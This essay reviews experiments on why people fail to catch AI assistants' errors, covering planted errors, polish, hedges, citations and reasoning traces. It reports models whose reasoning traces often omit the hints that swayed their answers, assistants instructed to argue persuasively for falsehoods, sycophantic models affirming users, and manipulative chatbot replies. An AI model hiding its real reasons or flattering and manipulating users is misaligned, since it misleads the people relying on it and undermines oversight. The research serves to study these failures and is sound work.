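In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted a faulty assistant followed it about as often under time pressure as without it. Some participants had only 30 seconds per question. The limit reduced accuracy without the assistant from 46.9 percent to 32.6 percent, but people followed the faulty assistant on 72 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent when they had no limit.

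The time limit did reduce people's ability to find the right answer themselves. Across the three experiments, the share of wrong answers that people rejected and replaced with the right one fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6 percent. A correct assistant also helped people more when they were short of time. Those who used it at least twice scored 71 percent when it was right, more than double the score of people working alone in the same time.

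In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. Among those who consulted the assistant, the catch rate rose from 20 to 42 percent, though they still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92 percent compared with 88), so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious.

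The same people also did much better without the assistant, and this raised the break-even:

| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Alone | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No money or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Money and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53% |

An assistant that was wrong half the time raised the first group's score by about 7 points and did not change the second group's. These break-even points are rough because the baselines come from one question per person. But it makes sense that people who are good at a task need a better assistant before it helps them, which is one reason a tool that improves a beginner's work may not improve an expert's.

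Shaw and Nave combined money and feedback, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues tested money without feedback. Some of their participants won 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. The sums were small, but a participant could win 60 cents, which was more than the base payment of 30 pence.

In Study 2, the money reduced requests for advice from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six and raised correct answers with AI from 10 percent to 17 percent. It had no clear effect on abstention, which stayed at 1 or 2 percent. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question. Abstention with AI rose from 2 percent to 8 percent, but it was 41 percent among people with the same stakes and no AI. Results were similar in Study 4, where people got the advice without asking.

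It isn't surprising that the money did little to increase abstention. Under these rules, people can expect to gain by answering whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong, and people with AI advice usually did think so. They were mistaken, and their losses were large for this experiment. Based on the published averages, people with stakes in Study 2 lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it.

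*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on feedback without money. Participants, mostly undergraduates, answered 30 questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers assigned the assistant an answer to each of the five and told it to argue for that answer as persuasively as it could. In the third of four experiments, the assistant argued for the right answer in the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in the first four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident in.

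Four wrong answers in a row made an assistant less persuasive only when participants were told the answers were wrong. Among participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record talked 67 percent out of their right answer, and the one with the bad record talked 21 percent out of theirs. Among those who got no feedback, the figures were 38 percent and 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

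When people without feedback disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was true and 48 percent of the time if it was false. They often resisted a false argument, but this didn't make them warier of the next one. Once the analyst stops opening the audits, she is in much the same position as these people.

Feedback doesn't always work quickly. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people had been unsure of their answer to the final question. The assistant persuaded 61 percent of them to switch, even after they had received feedback on four straight errors it had made. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance.

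### Who catches the errors

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*, consulted the assistant less and got more questions right when it was faulty. The link between trust and following wrong answers appeared in all three experiments. Reasoning scores did not predict whether people followed wrong answers in the second experiment, but they did when Shaw and Nave pooled the data.

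Choosing reviewers on this basis would be rash. Participants filled in the trust scale after the puzzles, so those who had just relied on the assistant may have reported more trust as a result. People who reason well also solve more of these puzzles themselves, and someone who already has the right answer can easily reject a wrong one.

Prior knowledge seems to help people a great deal in catching errors, but they mostly ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects. Jones and colleagues estimate from conversations they recorded that an assistant arguing for a falsehood would persuade 82 percent of people who had the right answer but were only 50 percent sure of it, compared with 60 percent of those who were 90 percent sure.

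### How far the results apply to real work

None of these experiments let people check the way the analyst could. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to looking things up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched the web. All three teams therefore measured whether people catch errors by thinking about them. The analyst could catch many more with the audit open beside her, but she might not open it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

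Tests with low stakes probably exaggerate how often people accept wrong answers. A participant who accepts a wrong answer about a turtle in an animated film loses 10 cents at most, whereas a professional may have to answer for the mistake. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI systems that explain their outputs, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies tested experts this way and found a much weaker bias. But experts differ from paid online participants in both knowledge and motivation, so it isn't clear which protected them, and a professional working outside her specialty may have only the motivation.

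In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's reviews of teaching videos. They changed some of its scores by at least two points on a scale of 1 to 5. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the system's scores and reasons and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the system could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some scores had been altered. For a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered score, participants agreed less with the altered score about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

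The teachers were using their own judgement, but conditions favoured them. Dong and colleagues counted only 26 of their 34 planted errors, dropping cases where the experts had no clear consensus or where spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. The teachers had also watched each video and committed to a score before they saw the system's, whereas the analyst sees the chatbot's summary first and may never form a view of her own. The experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), where the researchers planted errors in AI-written plans for essays and long reports, is closer to her work.

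The assistants in these experiments were also far less reliable than the ones people normally use. Shaw and Nave's was wrong half the time, the one in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, and Jones and colleagues deliberately had theirs argue for falsehoods. We can therefore infer little from these results about how often AI misleads people in practice, which depends mainly on how often it is wrong. The results may also overstate people's vigilance, because someone who meets an error in every second answer has many chances to become suspicious. If the analyst's chatbot gets only one summary in twenty wrong, the older research on automation complacency suggests that she would monitor it less. Unless she opens the audits, she could easily catch a smaller share of errors than the one in five that people caught in the laboratory.

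## Polish, confidence, length and citations as reasons not to check

Whether the analyst opens an audit may depend on how the summary looks. If it is well organised, firmly worded and full of references, she may feel that somebody has already checked. These features are *performed competence*, meaning that they make the model seem competent whether or not its output is right.

### How to isolate one feature

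To test how a feature such as polish affects belief, researchers take one answer, make two versions that differ only in that feature, and choose at random who sees which. Real polished and untidy answers would probably also differ in topic, difficulty and accuracy, so researchers would learn little about polish by comparing them. As with planted errors, they need both right and wrong answers. A feature helps people if it makes them believe right answers more and wrong answers less, but if it raises belief in both, it makes errors harder to catch.

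Researchers also need to measure belief and checking separately. They can measure belief by asking people how likely the answer is to be right, but to measure checking they have to record whether people opened a source or ran a search. Someone can doubt an answer and still use it unchecked, as the analyst's colleague did with his summary. Many experiments measure only belief, so they can't show that a feature stopped anyone from checking.

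### What a model knows and what its readers think it knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both now old, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the newer GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

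The researchers also measured the model's confidence in its answers, but did not show participants these numbers. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its next piece of text. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

The *calibration gap* is the difference between how sure a model is of an answer and how sure its users are. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues compared each side's confidence with the model's actual accuracy. If readers are 90 percent sure of a group of answers and 60 percent of them are right, their error for that group is 30 points. The expected calibration error averages these errors over *M* bands of confidence, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

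$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's.

The *discrimination gap* concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

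| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model (points) | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| AUC, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

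With default explanations, readers were much worse calibrated than the two older models, mostly because they were overconfident. The calibration gap for GPT-4o mini was only about 2 points, though readers still tended to be overconfident while the model was somewhat underconfident.

Steyvers and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerates how far people overestimate models, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model's confidence was low. GPT-4o mini got 85 percent of a broad sample of trivia questions right but only 63 percent of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have appeared to overestimate it.

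The discrimination gap is harder to explain away, because AUC doesn't depend on how many answers are right overall. It also matters more to someone with limited time. The analyst will open too few audits if she is too confident in general, but she will also open the wrong audits if she can't tell good summaries from bad ones.

### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of the same answer. Readers' confidence fell with each step down, for all three models. Some of the "not sure" explanations also included reasons for doubt, so the cleanest comparison is between versions that contained only "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

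Believing a firm statement more than a hesitant one makes sense if the speaker hesitates when unsure, but models often don't. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94 percent, regardless of quality. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz and received advice from either a person or a model. The human advisers used hedging words about 40 percent more often than the models did, which the researchers suggest is one reason people complied more with the models.

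Steyvers and colleagues then tested wording that followed the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" for confidence up to 65 percent, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent and "sure" above that. As the table shows, readers became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

UC Irvine (2025), announcing the results, described the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but each participant saw a mixture of wordings regardless of that confidence. The researchers afterwards kept only the ratings where the wording fit their rule for matching it to confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on those same ratings, which makes the rule look better than it is. The improvement is probably real, though. Averaged over every pair of cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20 points and the AUC was 0.65, both better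 than with default explanations.

Matched wording did not help people answer the questions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they gave the same answer 82 percent of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

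### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied length. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The longer the version, the more confident readers were in the answer, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, a difference that could easily be chance.

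This doesn't fully isolate the effect of length, because the longer explanations also gave more reasons. A better test would pad an explanation with words that add nothing. But the practical result is the same for someone deciding whether to check, since more text raised confidence without helping anyone spot errors.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured both what people did and what they believed. Its 308 participants each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, after seeing an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

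| What came with the answer | Follow rate when Theta was right | Follow rate when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people followed wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Based on these figures, explanations lead people to more right answers overall if the model is right more than about 30 percent of the time, as almost any current chatbot would be on questions like these. A designer could therefore have good reason to add explanations even though they make the remaining errors harder to catch.

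Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65 percent of people wrote a question they would like to ask next, compared with 28 percent when it gave an explanation. Asking the same model is a weak check, and Theta never replied to these questions. Explanations had a smaller and less certain effect on whether people opened sources. For wrong answers, people clicked on a source 28 percent of the time without an explanation and 22 percent with one, and across all answers, the drop could be due to chance.

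Some people read the explanations closely enough to catch mistakes. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants still followed wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations like this one 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when the explanation was consistent.

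### Formatting and finish

Researchers have less good evidence about headings, bullet points and tidy layout, partly because they tend to remove them. When Kim and colleagues first put their questions to ChatGPT, the answers ran from 48 to 213 words and varied in their use of paragraphs and lists. They then had it write a single paragraph each time so that this variation wouldn't interfere with their test.

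Ryser and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that people trust well-structured, fluent answers more, regardless of accuracy. But structure and fluency are different things, and a trust rating doesn't show whether anyone checked. Users fact-checked less when Claude produced a document or other artifact, which is more direct evidence, but those users had different tasks from everyone else.

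The idea that polished formatting discourages checking is plausible but largely untested, though an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could give people the same summary as either plain paragraphs or a finished report with headings and a table, plant the same errors in both, and record who opens the source document.

### Citations

Unlike polish, confidence and length, a citation gives readers something to check. It could therefore increase checking, or it could reassure people who never open the source.

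In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. For about half of those who saw citations, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five.

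Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their regression supports this only modestly. Valid citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and random ones by 0.27 points less, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. The researchers also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Random citations may therefore have raised trust a little or not at all, but they clearly raised it less than valid ones.

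Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations on 9.8 percent of the answers that had them. This overstates how often people read a source, because moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but the doubt may have come first, since people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it. When people checked random citations, they rated the answers about the same as answers with no citations (7.6 compared with 7.7), which suggests that checking removed any reassurance the links had given. Their trust in later answers did not change.

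In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 Americans saw answers that Google's AI search had written to nine questions. The text of each answer stayed the same, with or without links to references. Adding links raised trust by 0.09 on a seven-point scale, a reliable but tiny effect. Invalid references raised it as much as valid ones.

Li and Aral replaced only one reference in an answer, usually with a broken link, and left the others alone, so a reader could notice the change only by clicking on that reference. The experiment shows that people miss a bad reference among good ones, which is probably how most bad references appear in practice. It can't show that an answer with only invented references would seem as trustworthy.

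Google's answer about government policies to fight inflation recommended some measures that fight deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral had not planned this mistake, but they noticed it and left it in. Inflation was one of only three topics out of nine on which adding references significantly raised trust.

Real and relevant sources can help. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding them lowered the follow rate for bare wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised it for right ones. When Theta was wrong, even participants who opened a source gave the right answer only 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20 percent for those who had none. Participants chose whether to open a source, so some of that difference may come from differences between the people who did and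 those who didn't.

Of the 308 participants, 189 didn't click any sources. The rate of clicking was 26 percent in this online experiment, compared with 64 percent in an earlier study by the same team, in which sixteen people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for the researchers. The tasks differed, but being watched may well have made people more diligent, in which case clicking would be even rarer in everyday use.

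### Less trust does not always mean more checking

Li and Aral's results suggest that researchers can't infer checking from trust, though trust is much easier to measure. In a separate group, they coloured statements in the answer according to how well other web pages supported them. This lowered trust, but people also spent less time on the page. References raised both trust and time, at least on the first few questions.

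Li and Aral also report that people who trusted the answers more clicked more and spent less time on them. This is weak evidence about checking. Li and Aral counted every click, including those needed to fill in the ratings, so a click might not have involved a source. The differences were also very small. One extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page where people typically spent most of a minute.

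*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) recorded participants' link clicks and web searches. One way of displaying the model's uncertainty reduced both, although people agreed with the model no more than before. The researchers suspect that participants consulted the display instead of looking for outside evidence. A survey of trust or agreement would not have detected this drop in checking.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users were generally more likely to question or dispute an answer if it appealed to research, reports or experts, the opposite of what one would expect if such language simply put people at ease. But chatbots may mention research mostly on contested subjects, where people would argue anyway, and these conversation logs, like Anthropic's, don't capture checking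 done outside the chat.

### Why cheap signals lose their value

Magnus's point that an expert's style no longer shows expertise also applies to length and citations. These features took people effort to produce. Finding ten relevant references could take a colleague a day, so a well-referenced page was good evidence that she knew the subject.

How much a feature should reassure a reader depends on how much more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones:

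$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 70 percent of a colleague's summaries are right, and she polishes 80 percent of the right ones but only 20 percent of the wrong ones. Her right summaries are four times as likely to be polished as her wrong ones, so a polished summary from her is about 90 percent likely to be right. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70 percent of the time but polishes 95 percent of its summaries, right or wrong. A polished summary from the chatbot is still only 70 percent likely to be right. If the analyst trusts the chatbot's polished summaries as much as her colleague's, she will expect about one in ten to be wrong, when three in ten are.

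A model can give a wrong answer the same polish as a right one. To make their materials, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer to each question was correct, and its explanations had the same structure as those for the right answers. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models also justify wrong answers without being asked to, because once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation is an argument for it. They suspect that raters' preference for long explanations also contributes.

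Appeals to authority are even easier to produce. Biswas and Lin found language such as "research shows" in 31.9 percent of the answers they studied, but a web address in only 1.33 percent. Some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that chatbots often mention evidence without giving readers any way to inspect it.

The main objection is that polish is still evidence of accuracy if better models also write better. Suppose a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and polishes 95 percent of its answers, while a weak one is right 60 percent of the time and polishes 40 percent. Neither polishes its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Someone who sees an equal mix of answers from the two, without knowing which model wrote which, should prefer the polished ones, because 81 percent of those are right, compared with 62 percent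 of the rest. A reader who judges an anonymous web page by its prose may be reasoning the same way.

The objection doesn't help the analyst, who knows which chatbot she is using. If it is the strong model, its polished and unpolished answers are both right 90 percent of the time, so polish doesn't help her choose which audit to open. She would need a feature that differs between the right and wrong answers of a single model. Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues found few such features in default explanations. Their AUC of about 0.6 was only slightly better than guessing, though the text may have contained clues that they missed.

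To find out whether length, confident wording, layout and number of citations predict accuracy, researchers would need a large set of ordinary answers from several models, graded for accuracy by people who can't see the formatting. They could test each feature first across models and then within each model on questions of similar difficulty. Repeating the test on each new generation of models would show whether the link is weakening. A feature that predicts accuracy only across models can help the analyst choose a chatbot, while one that also predicts it within the chatbot she uses can help her choose which summaries to check.

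## Visible reasoning, admitted doubt and a neutral tone as reasons not to check

When the analyst checks a colleague's work, she usually worries that he was careless, too sure of himself or biased. A chatbot's answer can ease each of these worries and make her own check seem redundant. If the answer shows the steps behind a conclusion, the model seems to have checked its work already. If it marks one figure as uncertain, she may assume that any other doubtful figure would be marked too. If its tone is neutral, the model seems to have no stake in the answer.

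Visible reasoning, admitted doubt and a neutral tone can reassure even a user who has learned to distrust polished answers, because she would want these qualities in an honest expert. But she may also spot a mistake in the displayed steps, and a well-placed hedge can show her which figure to look up.

### Visible reasoning

Many current models write a long passage of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show the user this trace, but the largest companies mostly show a summary.

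In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such text affects people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

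| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. In their figures, the full trace had a milder effect, raising acceptance of right answers by 15 points but leaving acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each figure also rests on only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The apparent advantage of giving arguments on both sides, which they recommend, is within that range. People who saw both arguments told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the full trace, but accepted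 fewer of both. That is an improvement if using a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

More worryingly, clear reasoning was a poor reason for confidence. When participants said that a trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 44 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. They would have done only slightly worse by accepting every answer. Confusing reasoning was a fairly good warning. When participants found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and judged more of them correctly.

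Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice flaws in the reasoning itself. They used step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about pictured situations, each with one kind of flaw planted in it or left intact. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69 percent of the explanations with a contradiction, 66 percent of those with an invented detail, and 39 percent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16 percent of the sound ones, so they probably noticed the missing step in fewer than 39 percent of cases. Unlike a chatbot's users, these readers were asked directly about errors.

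Missing steps were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. People who overlooked a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. A trace that covers twelve of the audit's findings carefully but omits the thirteenth will look thorough to an analyst who hasn't read the audit.

A second model might not catch what she misses, because the six models had the same weakness. They found between 30 and 68 percent of the missing steps, compared with 70 to 94 percent of the contradictions. When the researchers told models to look specifically for omissions, detection rose to 90 percent, but the models also objected to half of the sound explanations.

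There is much less evidence about visible self-correction, where a model revises its answer in front of the user. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people's trust rose slightly when a model refined its plans, but the change could have been due to chance. The study didn't measure checking, so it can't show whether people who watch a model correct one mistake stop looking for others.

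Records of real conversations are also inconclusive. Biswas and Lin compared how often users asked a chatbot to support its answer with how often they disputed it. When answers had a visible reasoning trace, users' responses leaned towards disputes in one collection of conversations and towards requests for support in the other. The two collections cover different products and users, so this difference may have little to do with the traces.

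### What the displayed reasoning leaves out

Even a reasoning trace without a visible flaw may not show what led the model to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

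How much this matters depends on how the reader uses the reasoning. If the trace is a calculation, she can redo it, and a valid calculation supports its result however the model arrived at it. The risk is greater when she can't verify the steps and treats them as an account of why the model gave its answer. Suppose the analyst asks which finding in the audit is the most serious and mentions that her manager suspects the procurement office. The chatbot picks procurement and gives three reasons from the audit. If it picked procurement because of her remark and the trace doesn't mention this, she will mistake the answer for independent support for her manager's suspicion.

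### Admitted doubt

A *hedge* is a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the main experiment on hedges in chatbot answers, by some of the team that later tested explanations and sources. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source, so their situation was more like the analyst's than in most of these experiments. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge.

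People in that group agreed with the AI 75 percent of the time and got 73 percent of the questions right, compared with 81 percent and 64 percent for people who saw no hedges. People with no AI got 74 percent right and took less time. The hedges undid most of the loss in accuracy caused by a system that the researchers had made very unreliable. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

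Hedges also seem to have prompted some checking. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web themselves for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the unhedged ones. They didn't click the AI's links more often when it hedged. The search figures are self-reported and may be unreliable, because participants in the same experiment said they had based their answers on reading the linked sources about twice as often as they clicked a link, perhaps because some counted reading the titles.

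Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Any effect the hedges had on accuracy came from making people more cautious, which helps when half the answers are wrong. Caution helps much less with a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, unless the hedges are on the answers that need checking.

Suppose the analyst has 100 summaries, 10 of which contain an error, and has time to check 20. She starts with the hedged ones and finds every error in the summaries she checks.

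| Where the model hedges | Errors among hedged summaries | Errors among unhedged summaries | Errors she finds in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On 20 summaries, mostly the doubtful ones | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 8 |
| On 20 summaries at random | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 2 on average |
| On all 100 | 10 of 100 | none to compare | 2 on average |
| On none | none to compare | 10 of 100 | 2 on average |

When hedges mark the summaries more likely to be wrong, she can find four times as many errors with the same amount of checking. If every summary has a hedge, the hedges are still true, because any summary might be wrong, but they don't help her choose which ones to check. She will probably learn to skip them, as people skip the standard warning under a chat window.

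Random hedges may be worse than none, because they make the unhedged summaries look safer than they are. One participant in the medical experiment wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people rely heavily on plain statements as well as on confidently worded ones. If the analyst trusts unhedged summaries in the same way, she checks only the 20 hedged ones, finds two errors and feels sure of the other 80, which contain eight.

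Research on models' own wording suggests that their hedges have often been closer to the random kind. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which models' stated doubt did not reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a user most needs to know how sure the model is. But better hedges are possible, because the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and wording matched to it helped readers do the same. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also describes further training that brought models' hedges closer to their actual uncertainty.

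Outside the laboratory, users question hedged answers only slightly more than other answers. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was 10 percent higher after hedged answers than after others. This may be because chatbots hedge more on subjects that people would ask about anyway. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, users made somewhat more requests for support after hedged answers but fewer objections, perhaps because they were less inclined to argue with a model that had already admitted doubt.

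Hedging may do little to make readers of visible reasoning report more errors. Park and colleagues varied the wording of their explanations and found that people reported an error in 50 percent of the hedged ones, 47 percent of the plainly worded ones and about 40 percent of the confident ones. The wording seems to have mattered mainly when it was confident. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so some of the reports were false alarms.

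Hedging also has a drawback for developers. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges answered more questions correctly but were less willing to use the system again. One complained that it was "very non-committal". Microsoft nevertheless recommends first-person hedges in its guidance for designers, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

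### A neutral tone

People often ask a chatbot for an outside opinion because they expect it to be neutral. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot takes the user's side. They tested 11 models on web forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour 51 percent of the time.

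Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), an article about the research, reports that the models seldom told users directly that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A friend who talked like this would sound as though she had thought the matter through.

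In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, and they trusted the chatbot more. The researchers had chosen the verdict before anyone described a conflict, so the experiment compares two biased advisers, with no neutral one. Some of the difference may come from the critical version making people feel guilty.

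Some participants took these verdicts for impartial judgement. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants given the approving AI described it as "objective" and "fair" about as often as those given the critical one. Stanford University interprets the similar rates as a sign that users can't tell when an AI is being too agreeable. The comments alone can't establish that, because someone may notice that an AI is too agreeable without mentioning objectivity. They do show that at least some users can mistake a predetermined verdict for a fair one, whether it approves or criticises.

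The published paper adds better evidence from another experiment, in which 801 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply, supposedly from either a person or an AI. Approving replies swayed people more if they saw the adviser as objective. But Cheng and colleagues measured this impression rather than assigning it, so some people may have called the adviser objective because it had convinced them. The supposed source made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict, which counts against the idea that they defer to a reply just because a machine wrote it.

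Tone made no significant difference to those judgements either. In a third experiment, with 804 people, the researchers worded the same verdicts either warmly, like a close friend, or in a neutral, machine-like style. Both versions swayed participants about equally. This experiment, the most direct test of tone in the group, doesn't support the claim that neutral wording is especially persuasive. It doesn't show whether neutral wording persuades people more than open advocacy, or whether it makes them less likely to look for another view. To find out, researchers could present the same biased recommendation as either a balanced assessment or a sales pitch, and record who looks up the alternatives.

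People may find open advocacy easier to spot than subtler manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), 34 young adults compared pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. They readily objected to replies that seemed biased or commercially motivated, but often missed flattery, politeness and padding, which resemble a chatbot's ordinary manner, especially if they were absorbed in the task or doubted their own judgement. Outside the study, users have no second reply for comparison, so they probably notice less.

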